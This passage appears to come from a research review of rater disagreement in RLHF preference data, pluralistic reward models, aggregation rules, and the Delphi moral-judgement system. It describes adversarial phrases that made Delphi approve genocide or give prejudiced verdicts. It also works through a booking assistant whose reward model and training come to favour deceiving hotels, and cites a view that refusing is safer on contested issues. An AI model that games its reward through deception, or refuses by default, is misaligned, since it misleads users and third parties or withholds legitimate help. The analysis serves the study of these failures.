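Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM dataset for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). The researchers put the typical rater's rate much higher, at 56%, and a robustness check on about 44,000 pairs gave a similar figure. That check probably included different replies to the same prompt, given how many pairs it had, and different replies ought to get different scores.

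The researchers then examined 44 cases of inconsistent ratings in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A single rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

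These counts do not show how common each category is, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of the content. They called a rating a non-attitude when they could think of no reasonable preference about the exchange, so all 18 greetings and similar exchanges predictably fell into that category.

Some of the repeats may not have come from separate occasions. Several are from later turns, in which PRISM offers two replies from the same model. If the two replies were identical, a rater may have scored them differently because the task seemed to call for a choice.

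PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers tested the effect of wording instead. They found seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful. In those four, 8% of the responses put the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. The three equivalent pairs gave these results:

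| Subject of the pair | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

On the app prompts, many people scored the two wordings very differently, but the differences nearly cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, one wording scored 15 points higher on average, and asking more people would not remove that gap. This is the paper's best evidence for step 5, but it rests on a single pair of prompts whose equivalence is debatable, because one is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering.

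### Dropping the most inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results, however, support smaller effects.

The researchers divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported 18.6% seems to be the two combined, or 28 prompts. Dropping the less consistent raters therefore changed about 11% of the verdicts. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since dropping a random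 half could also change the verdict on closely divided prompts.

The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about half of that, or 6.6 points.

A more serious problem is how the paper identifies inconsistent raters. Since nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

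inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected for a random set of that rater's scores

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but a theme can contain both mild and serious prompts. Suppose five privacy prompts deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A rater who gives those scores, and spreads their other scores just as widely, has a ratio of about 1. A rater who gives all five prompts a 90 but varies their scores on other subjects has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. The measure may therefore favour raters who react to the topic over raters who judge each request.

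That could also explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm. Someone who scores every prompt on a worrying topic near the top of the scale has a high average and a small spread. If so, the 13.2-point gap is weak evidence that people without real preferences are more permissive.

Filtering might also remove people whose views are unusual but real. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter would not single out a demographic group. But traits also explained just 2% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves, so a filter could still remove many people who share an opinion without changing the demographic mix. In PluriHarms, it would mostly remove the more permissive raters.

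A filter based on repeated questions would be fairer to unusual views, because someone who sincerely sees no harm in lying to a hotel will say so both times. It would still remove people who are torn between honesty and the user's money, even though their hesitation may be a reasonable response to a hard case. The paper leaves open whether any filter of this kind leads to a better reward model.

### Is a choice made 75% of the time a preference?

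Unstable answers can still be informative. Suppose a rater chooses the illness message over the honest request in 75% of the contexts in which the developer asks. That looks like a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score difference of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for constructed preferences, when the answers vary because the rater weighs real considerations differently. But they object that the same percentage can arise without any preference. A rater who always picks the first reply will choose the illness message 75% of the time if it comes first in 75% of the pairs.

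Developers can correct for order simply by showing each reply first half the time. This rater's choices of A then fall to 50%, and the score difference drops to zero. Pure guessing also does little damage, since it pulls score differences towards zero without favouring one reply. So a 75% preference is usable if the developer has balanced the features that should not matter. Wording is harder to balance than order because there are too many ways to phrase a request, and the reactor prompts suggest that phrasing can move even the average.

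The most basic check is whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items before each repeat. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a bill of $5,000. The resulting estimate is rough. If a rater is consistent 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

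Repeated ratings cannot reveal that raters interpret a question differently, because a rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting will do so every time. To find these differences, the researchers recommend interviewing some raters about how they understood the question. They also suggest replacing broad terms with specific ones, such as "accurate" or "clearly written", and adding an "unsure" option. Forced choices can hide much indecision, at least in language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing between two values, and every model did so at least 48% of the time.

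### When several answers are acceptable

Raters may also split because both answers are good. "Malaysia's independence" could mean the Federation of Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that picking one winning reply can discard others that are just as valid.

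In a study with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on local issues, three participants per prompt marked each of three replies as acceptable or not and gave a reason. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies, so a developer who kept only the most widely accepted reply would have discarded at least one other that most raters found acceptable.

The 79% mostly reflects how readily people accepted replies, which they did 65% of the time overall. If every judgement had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% therefore can't show that the discarded replies express distinct cultural perspectives.

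The written reasons provide some evidence that they do. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic reply. Two of them also accepted a reply that discussed the tension between national identity and business custom, and gave that discussion as their reason.

A rater who accepts two replies may still prefer one of them. A comparison would record only that preference, not that the other reply was also acceptable. The study measured whether raters accepted a reply, not whether it was valid from some cultural or historical perspective. Chua and colleagues propose that training should preserve the whole set of valid replies, a standard they call Validity-Preserving Consistency, but they did not develop a method to do this.

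### Raters whose judgement shifts during the work

Working conditions could also change how people rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress, for example from reading disturbing material, could push many raters' choices in the same direction. They suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer replies that immediately validate the user's feelings and postpone practical advice.

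In their model, a fraction f of the ratings come from people in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, so the overall share choosing that reply rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a share of 50% becomes 53%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. Policy training can amplify this difference. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the validating reply over the other by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

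More ratings collected under the same conditions would not remove the shift. They might also add less precision than independent ratings would, because people who share a workplace may make similar errors. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average is only as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure a shift in any rater, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing replies. One of their testable predictions is that a rater's preference for validating replies should grow with their total exposure to distressing material, but checking this would require access to a company's records. A developer who has timestamps and rater identities could look for drift within work sessions, after ruling out changes in the prompts,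 models and instructions.

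## Objectives that keep the disagreement instead of averaging it

Suppose raters compare three replies, A, B and C. A third of the raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

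No single ranking fits these votes. The ranking A, B, C implies that everyone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but the actual shares are two-thirds, two-thirds, and one-third. The ranking's mean squared error is (1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) ÷ 3 = 0.22, and no other ranking does better. Three equally weighted reward models, one for each group's ranking, match all three shares exactly.

A Bradley-Terry model can reduce the error to 0.03 by giving all three replies the same score and so predicting 50% for every pair. But a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry model's scores can still exaggerate a majority preference. If 60% of raters prefer one reply to another, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either will, after training on the fitted scores at τ = 0.1, give the majority's reply 98% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues,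 2025) proposes avoiding this by training several reward models, each with its own policy.

### What pairwise calibration requires

Each reward model in the set has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any two replies to a prompt,

predicted share = total weight of the reward models that score the first reply higher

calibration error = average of (predicted share − share of raters who prefer the first reply)²

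A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if its error, averaged over prompts and pairs of replies from the reference policy, is at most ε. A low error is therefore little evidence about actions that this policy rarely takes.

Halpern and colleagues prove four results about such sets.

**Finding a perfect set is NP-hard.** Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one. This is true even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, and even though a perfect set of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward models always exists for m replies. The problem is hard because it requires telling which combinations of shares a group of consistent raters could produce. This is easy with three replies, because a consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. The opening example reaches that limit, and a circle with 70%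 support for each step would be impossible. With many replies, there are far too many such conditions to check.

**A small set can come close.** An error of ε requires at most 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, which is 5 for an error of 0.05 and 25 for 0.01. In the proof, k raters are drawn at random and their preferences serve as the reward models. If a share p of all raters prefer the first reply, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average sample, so a good set exists. But a developer can't build it this way, because nobody observes a rater's preferences over every possible reply.

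**Removing extreme members adds a limited amount of error.** A calibrated set might include a reward model that most people would find objectionable. A reward model's disagreement rate is how often it disagrees with a random rater about a random pair. Let D be the lowest disagreement rate of any reward model. For any β of at least 2, call a reward model an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds βD + (β + 1)√ε. Outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and removing them all leaves a set with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². For example, if D is 5%, ε is 0.0001 and β is 11, an outlier disagrees with raters more than 67% of the time, and the error after removal is at most 0.0121.

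This guarantee is weak when raters disagree a lot. In MultiPref, a public dataset with four human votes per pair, on average 63% of raters side with the majority, so D is about 37%. The outlier threshold then passes 100% once β reaches 2.7, and at that value outliers can still hold 59% of the weight under the theorem. Removing the members that disagree most with the population may also remove the minority views that the set was meant to keep.

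**The result generalises from finite data.** Collecting only a few votes per pair adds the same expected amount to the measured error of every set of reward models, so it doesn't favour one set over another. The gap between measured and true error shrinks roughly as √(kd/N), ignoring logarithms, where k is the number of reward models in the set, N is the number of pairs and d measures how flexible each model is. The constants are large, however. For four reward models that each add a linear layer to 4,096 fixed features, the formula guarantees a gap below 0.1 only with more than five billion pairs. Experiments therefore have to show whether the method works with realistic amounts of data.

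### Training the set in stages

Halpern and colleagues build the set one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the share of raters who preferred each reply, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's predicted share from the raters' share. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new reward model to fit the residuals.
4. Add it to the set and readjust all the weights to minimise the squared error.
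5. Repeat from step 2 until the error on separate data stops falling.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a message claiming that the user is ill over an honest request for a favour. The first reward model scores the illness message higher, so the set predicts that 100% of raters will prefer it, and the residual is −0.4. This pushes the second reward model to score the honest request higher. Weights of 0.6 on the first model and 0.4 on the second then match the votes on that pair.

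The researchers trained sets of up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, on four datasets. They compared each set with an ideal single reward model that picks the majority's side on every test pair. Sets of two to four reward models had lower error than this ideal model on all four datasets, and the improvement tapered off at around six models.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. When a share p of raters side with the majority on a pair, the ideal single model has a squared error of (1 − p)². Predicting 50% has an error of (p − 0.5)², which is lower by 0.75 − p. If the average majority in a dataset is below 75%, a developer could therefore beat the ideal single model with two exactly opposite reward models of equal weight, which together predict 50% for every pair. The table applies this calculation to the four datasets.

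| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Error of always predicting 50%, relative to the ideal single model | Correlation between members' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower | −0.33 to 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower | −0.06 to 0.43 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from reward models | 76% | 0.01 higher | 0.15 to 0.35 |
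| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher | 0.22 to 0.50 |

The result on Reddit TL;DR, a set of summaries, is the best evidence that the method learns where people disagree, because always predicting 50% would do much worse there. On MultiPref, beating the ideal single model shows very little.

The last column shows how similarly the members of each set ranked 100 replies to each of 50 new prompts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The low values show that the members differ, but two noisy reward models would also have a low correlation. Halpern and colleagues give examples of the replies that five members ranked first. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, these replies were all cautious and neutral, with different emphases. For a prompt about the most difficult sport, two of the five members ranked the same reply first. These members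 seem to differ more in style than in values, perhaps because the language model's replies varied little in other ways. The researchers used each reward model to select replies instead of training a policy on it, so the experiments don't show how different such policies would be.

### Why pooled votes do not reveal the raters' groups

Different groups of raters can produce the same votes, so the members of a calibrated set don't necessarily represent the views of real groups. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B to C and the other half prefer C to B to A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half prefer B to A to C and the other half prefer C to A to B, yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Pooled votes can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected, so Halpern and colleagues aim for any set that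 matches the votes and don't try to reconstruct the groups.

A developer could learn more by asking each rater to rank all three replies or name a favourite, or by recording who cast each vote. Halpern and colleagues leave out raters' identities because, they argue, people's preferences shift with context, people with the same background often disagree, and small groups provide too little data to train on. In PluriHarms, raters' traits were weakly linked to their harm ratings, which supports the claim that people with the same background often disagree.

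The theorems also assume that each rater has a fixed preference about every pair. If the honest request gets 40% of the votes only because some raters click carelessly, a calibrated set will give 40% of its weight to a view that nobody holds.

### Reward models that output a spread of scores

Another approach keeps a single reward model but has it estimate a distribution of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning* to deal with hidden context, which is information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's values or an assumption about whether the user is really ill. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context.

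The developer can then account for the spread when training a policy. Suppose 60% of people value the illness message at 5 and the honest request at 2, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 3. The illness message has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.4. But the honest request is worth at least 2 to everyone, so a policy that ranks replies by the low end of their distributions would choose it.

Many of these models describe each reply's scores by a bell curve with an average r and a spread s. The chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is then

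Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged, so votes can't determine the scale of either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two extra facts about each reply are enough: how likely its score is to exceed a low threshold, and how likely it is to exceed a high one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a reply that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2.

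In simulations with known averages and spreads, the thresholds let the model recover both. The evidence from real data is weaker. When an eight-billion-parameter reward model was trained on MultiPref, its accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, was 60.4% with Bradley-Terry, 60.9% with a bell-curve model without thresholds, and 60.5% to 61.3% with thresholds. With training on HelpSteer2, the figures were 60.4%, 60.4% and 61.3% to 61.8%. Gains on RewardBench, another benchmark, were larger with training on MultiPref, rising from 72.6% accuracy with Bradley-Terry to between 80.7% and 83.1%.

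These gains may come from learning from a better judge rather than from measuring disagreement better. The threshold labels came from an existing reward model, which itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench, or from language models acting as judges. Training an ordinary reward model on the same labels would test this. A single judge's labels also contain no disagreement between people, so they can't show how far people's opinions of a reply differ.

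A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when half of the raters love a reply and the other half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network that turns random noise into a score over ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and reply. Running it 32 times with different noise produces 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

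They tested the model on replies from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Ratings of the same reply differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of replies got both low and high ratings. They measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. This distance averaged 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of ratings for every reply. For ratings of correctness, the diffusion model beat the baseline on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but did slightly worse on two others. The comparison didn't include a model that fits a separate bell curve to each reply, so it doesn't show that the predicted distributions need multiple peaks.

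The diffusion model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the replies that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by at least two points. But they also formed separate clusters for 38% of the replies on which raters nearly agreed. A developer who treated clusters as a sign of disagreement would therefore be correct about 53% of the time, compared with 43% for replies picked at random. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each reply's average score to avoid risky choices improved the choice of the best reply by less than 0.4 percentage points.

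Models of this kind also lose information that a set of reward models keeps. They record how much opinions of each reply vary, but not which opinions come from the same person. With bell curves, the reply with the higher average always gets the predicted majority, so the model can't predict a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Distributions of other shapes can produce a circle, but if the three scores are drawn independently, the smallest of the three majorities can be at most 62%, a mathematical limit known since the 1960s, so these models can't reproduce the two-thirds majorities in the opening example.

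### Building a reward model for one person

The most direct way to keep people's views separate is to learn a reward model for each person. This normally requires many labels from each person, and it assumes they already know what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, replaced most of the labelling with a conversation. A person comments on a few varied examples of behaviour, then responds to a language model's guesses about which features matter to them and its suggestions of others to consider. The conversation then turns to the example about which the model is most uncertain. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for a language model that judges new behaviour on that person's behalf.

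In the first study, 21 people decided whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people chose what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Each participant also labelled 50 cases, which the researchers used to train and test the models. The table compares the conversation with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person.

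| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing there, despite having 21 times as much data as each personal network. Participants meant different things by "respectful". Together they used 12 different features, and only one pair used exactly the same ones. In the car study, participants agreed more, and pooling their labels worked almost as well as training on each person's own.

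Reflection helped in both studies, although the estimate from nine people is imprecise (an improvement of 4 to 27 points). In the car study, labelling 30 cases produced a more accurate model than the conversation did, and took about seven minutes rather than an average of 18. The system used GPT-3.5, so a newer language model might do better.

A conversation can also change the view it is meant to record. Some participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. This may help people who have no settled view. But the participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the model captured values they already held or values the system had suggested.

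### Deciding what to do about a known split

All of these methods describe a disagreement without settling what the system should do about it. Blair and colleagues leave the question of how to combine individual reward models to future work. To compare the options, add a third reply to the hotel example, one that tells the user to accept the loss:

| Reply | Value to 60% of people | Value to the other 40% |
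|---|---|---|
| Illness message | 5 | 0 |
| Honest request | 2 | 3 |
| Accept the loss | 0 | 1 |

Under **majority rule**, the illness message wins, with 60% support against either alternative. This rule counts everyone equally and needs only the vote shares. Its main drawback is that the same 40% may lose every time, however strongly they feel. It also gives no answer when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

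Ordinary training on pooled comparisons doesn't reliably follow this rule. Wang, He and colleagues, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, note that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data in effect applies a Borda count, which ranks each reply by its average share of the vote against all the others. The illness message averages 60%. The honest request gets 40% against the illness message and 100% against accepting the loss, so it averages 70% and wins. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the honest request to the illness message, when only 40% do. If raters had never seen the reply that accepts the loss, the illness message would have won, so the result depends on which replies the developer included.

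**Protecting the worst-off group** means picking the reply whose lowest value to any group is highest, which here is the honest request. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF that applies this rule to clusters of raters. The rule prevents a majority from ignoring a minority, but it can let a tiny group decide for everyone. If 1% of people object to any attempt to get the money back, and value the first two replies at −1 and the third at 0, the system will tell all users to accept the loss.

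To apply the rule, a developer also needs to know the groups and have their scores on the same scale, and pooled votes provide neither. In the two populations whose votes all split 50–50, protecting the worst-off would favour B in the first, where B is everyone's second choice, and A in the second. A developer with only the pooled votes can't tell whether the rule favours A or B.

**Letting each user choose** gives the illness message to people who don't mind the lie and the honest request to the rest. Everyone gets their favourite, which makes this the best rule for matters that affect only the user, such as tone or length. It is harder to defend here because the lie harms the hotel, which has no say. Personalised systems may also reinforce users' biases and deepen social divisions. Halpern and colleagues see this as a reason to offer a small set of policies instead of one tailored to each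 person.

The assistant can **offer a slate of answers**, here the illness message and the honest request, and let the user decide. The user may discover an option they hadn't thought of, and the developer doesn't have to know the user's values in advance. But the user has more to read, and the system has to run several policies for each request. An assistant that makes bookings by itself can't act on both answers. The assistant would also still be suggesting a lie, and 40% of people may think it should never do that.

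Halpern and colleagues also suggest picking a policy at random in proportion to its weight, which keeps creative work varied. For the hotel question, with weights of 60% and 40%, this would give users their favourite reply 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% under majority rule. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split, though they warn that a seemingly neutral answer can still frame the question in one side's favour.

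## Searching for actions that a learned objective scores wrongly

All methods of handling disagreement start from ratings, so they don't help with actions that nobody has rated. To find out whether an objective scores such actions wrongly, a developer has to search for them.

Adversarial probing is a search for actions that the specification misjudges. The searcher may be a person trying to make the system fail or a program that alters an action until its score is wrong. Random testing instead draws actions from ordinary use and counts the errors. If the booking assistant's reference policy deceives a hotel only once in 10,000 bookings, a random test of 1,000 bookings will probably miss the deception, but a program that searches for the highest fitted score finds it straight away.

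Suppose the program then makes 100 attempts, and 80 of them produce a deceptive booking with an inflated score. This 80% hit rate doesn't measure how common the error is in ordinary use, where it still affects 0.01% of bookings. The hit rate depends on which bookings the program tries, so a better search would raise it even if the reward model stayed the same. For the same reason, a search that finds no errors doesn't show that they are rare, because only a random sample can put a limit on their frequency.

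Rare errors matter because policy training also searches for high scores. At τ = 0.2, training made the one-in-10,000 deception account for 69% of all bookings. ReQueST probes the reward model while it is still being trained, using queries that maximize predicted reward. Developers can also probe a written specification with generated cases.

### Delphi and its training data

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi on the web, giving the public an unusual chance to probe a learned objective. Users typed in a description of an action, and Delphi returned a moral verdict such as "it's rude". The main account of the project is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 journal paper by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues.

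The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday actions that they compiled from existing datasets. The largest of these is Social Chemistry. Its makers took situations from an advice column, two Reddit forums and a set of short stories, and asked crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them, for example, that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Other datasets supplied stories with a moral and an immoral ending, clear-cut everyday situations, and social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. The raters were mostly educated white Americans.

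The collection contains far fewer human judgements than examples. *Can machines learn morality?*, an earlier version of the paper by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), reports that the researchers turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million examples, or five per rule. They rephrased actions as questions, added context, and paired rules with their opposites. They kept the original labels and trained one 11-billion-parameter language model on all of them. Where raters had disagreed about similar actions, the model had to give a single answer. One of the source datasets had also deliberately left out divisive subjects such as capital punishment.

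At least two of three crowdworkers judged Delphi's answer plausible for 92.8% of held-out examples. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, scored 79.5%. On a stricter measure, Delphi picked the correct label (good, bad or up to the individual) in 80.4% of cases, compared with 40.6% for a program that always picks the most common label.

Adding more data of the same kind improved accuracy only modestly. Accuracy was 86.9% with 0.1% of the training set (about 1,400 examples) and 93.2% with the full set, so a thousandfold increase in data removed just under half of the errors. Adding variety helped more. A training set that mixed bare actions ("speaking") with detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, while a set seven times larger with only bare actions gave 87.1%.

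### What the public found

Delphi went online on 14 October, and six days later The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) listed many failures. Delphi rated drunk driving as wrong but "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one" as acceptable. Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it rate almost any act as acceptable, including genocide. Adding "without apologizing" made it rate harmless acts, such as making pancakes, as rude. It labelled "having an abortion" as okay but "aborting a baby" as murder.

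Delphi also gave prejudiced answers. It approved of a white supremacist slogan and rated being straight more acceptable than being gay. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it rated a white man walking towards you at night as okay but gave a racist answer when the man was Black.

The added phrases seem to have worked because the training data, the Norm Bank, had too few examples that weigh a terrible act against a benefit, a shortage that Jiang and colleagues note. Crowdworkers had no reason to write a rule about whether genocide is acceptable if it makes people happy. If phrases about happiness mostly accompanied harmless acts in the data, a model could learn to treat them as a good sign without learning that some acts outweigh them. The booking assistant's reward model has the same problem when deception brings savings.

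GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi agreed with people 92.1% of the time in the laboratory and a little over 80% in public use, where it received 3 million different queries within weeks. Many public users were trying to make Delphi fail and many others were just curious, but nobody measured how many queries came from each group. The public figure therefore measures neither how often Delphi errs on ordinary questions nor how bad its worst errors are.

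### How the researchers changed Delphi

Delphi's team quickly added filters and disclaimers, and made users tick boxes confirming that they understood the system's limits. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that after three updates, the system answered "It's wrong" to the question about genocide that makes everybody happy. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, found that some of the silliest verdicts, such as one condemning mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children, were gone by version 1.0.4. They still thought the output laughable. Delphi's output rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful.

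A slower repair used the public's queries as training data. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three crowdworkers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and these corrections.

To test it, they combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement with the Declaration as an error. Because a model might read such a sentence as a claim about how the world is, they also tested a version with "should have".

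| Measure | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on rights, "have the right" | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Errors on rights, "should have the right" | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on Norm Bank examples, three labels | 80.4% | 80.2% |

The last row shows why the laboratory test had given so little warning. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed when retraining halved the errors about people's rights, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed both the errors and the improvement.

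About 57 of the 8,094 statements in the first row still produced errors. In the original model, errors had been most common for poor and homeless people and for people from regions in conflict. Delphi was also unreliable on the norms of other cultures. It correctly judged a kiss on the cheek to be a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it judged eating with the left hand to be normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

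The researchers' last repair is a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts with verdicts from ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill". The system splits a description into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, then adds the verdicts from the rules. It looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict each other, giving more weight to Delphi's verdicts on the whole description, and takes a majority vote. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict was positive on achieving a greater good and negative on mass genocide. The rules against killing also gave negative verdicts, and the final verdict was negative.

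The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain is hard to interpret because the researchers chose those queries partly for being hard for Delphi, and almost any model has an advantage on a test made up of a different model's mistakes.

### The case against a model of moral judgement

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that such repairs don't address the main problem. They call systems like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy".

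A high score on held-out examples is reassuring only if the examples represent the situations that call for moral judgement, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like. Short descriptions also leave out context. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The labels also mix moral judgements with other kinds. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement.

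Their second argument is against pooling moral judgments. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight is close to the truth because the ox has a weight, but moral questions have no such measurement to converge on. A majority can also be prejudiced, as many Europeans are against Roma people. Societies have abandoned views that nearly everyone once held, such as support for slavery, because dissenters could argue against them. A model that turns today's average into a verdict gives nobody a way to argue back, and nobody is clearly responsible for its output.

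Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes what people think and doesn't prescribe what anyone ought to do. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, without endorsing them. They took inspiration from the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. They argue that learning from cases depends less on the researchers' own values than choosing a few principles would, and that people's moral views have more in common than the disputes suggest. They concede that crowdworkers share prejudices, and answer with Rawls's later view that general principles and judgements about cases should correct each other. They also say Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions.

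Talat and colleagues anticipated the distinction between describing and prescribing. They argue that a verdict that an action is wrong ranks it below the alternatives, whatever the model's makers intended. The later experiments support this argument. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, so its predictions determined what another system wrote. Their human-rights test also measures errors against the Declaration rather than against crowdworkers' beliefs. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't suit a purely descriptive model.

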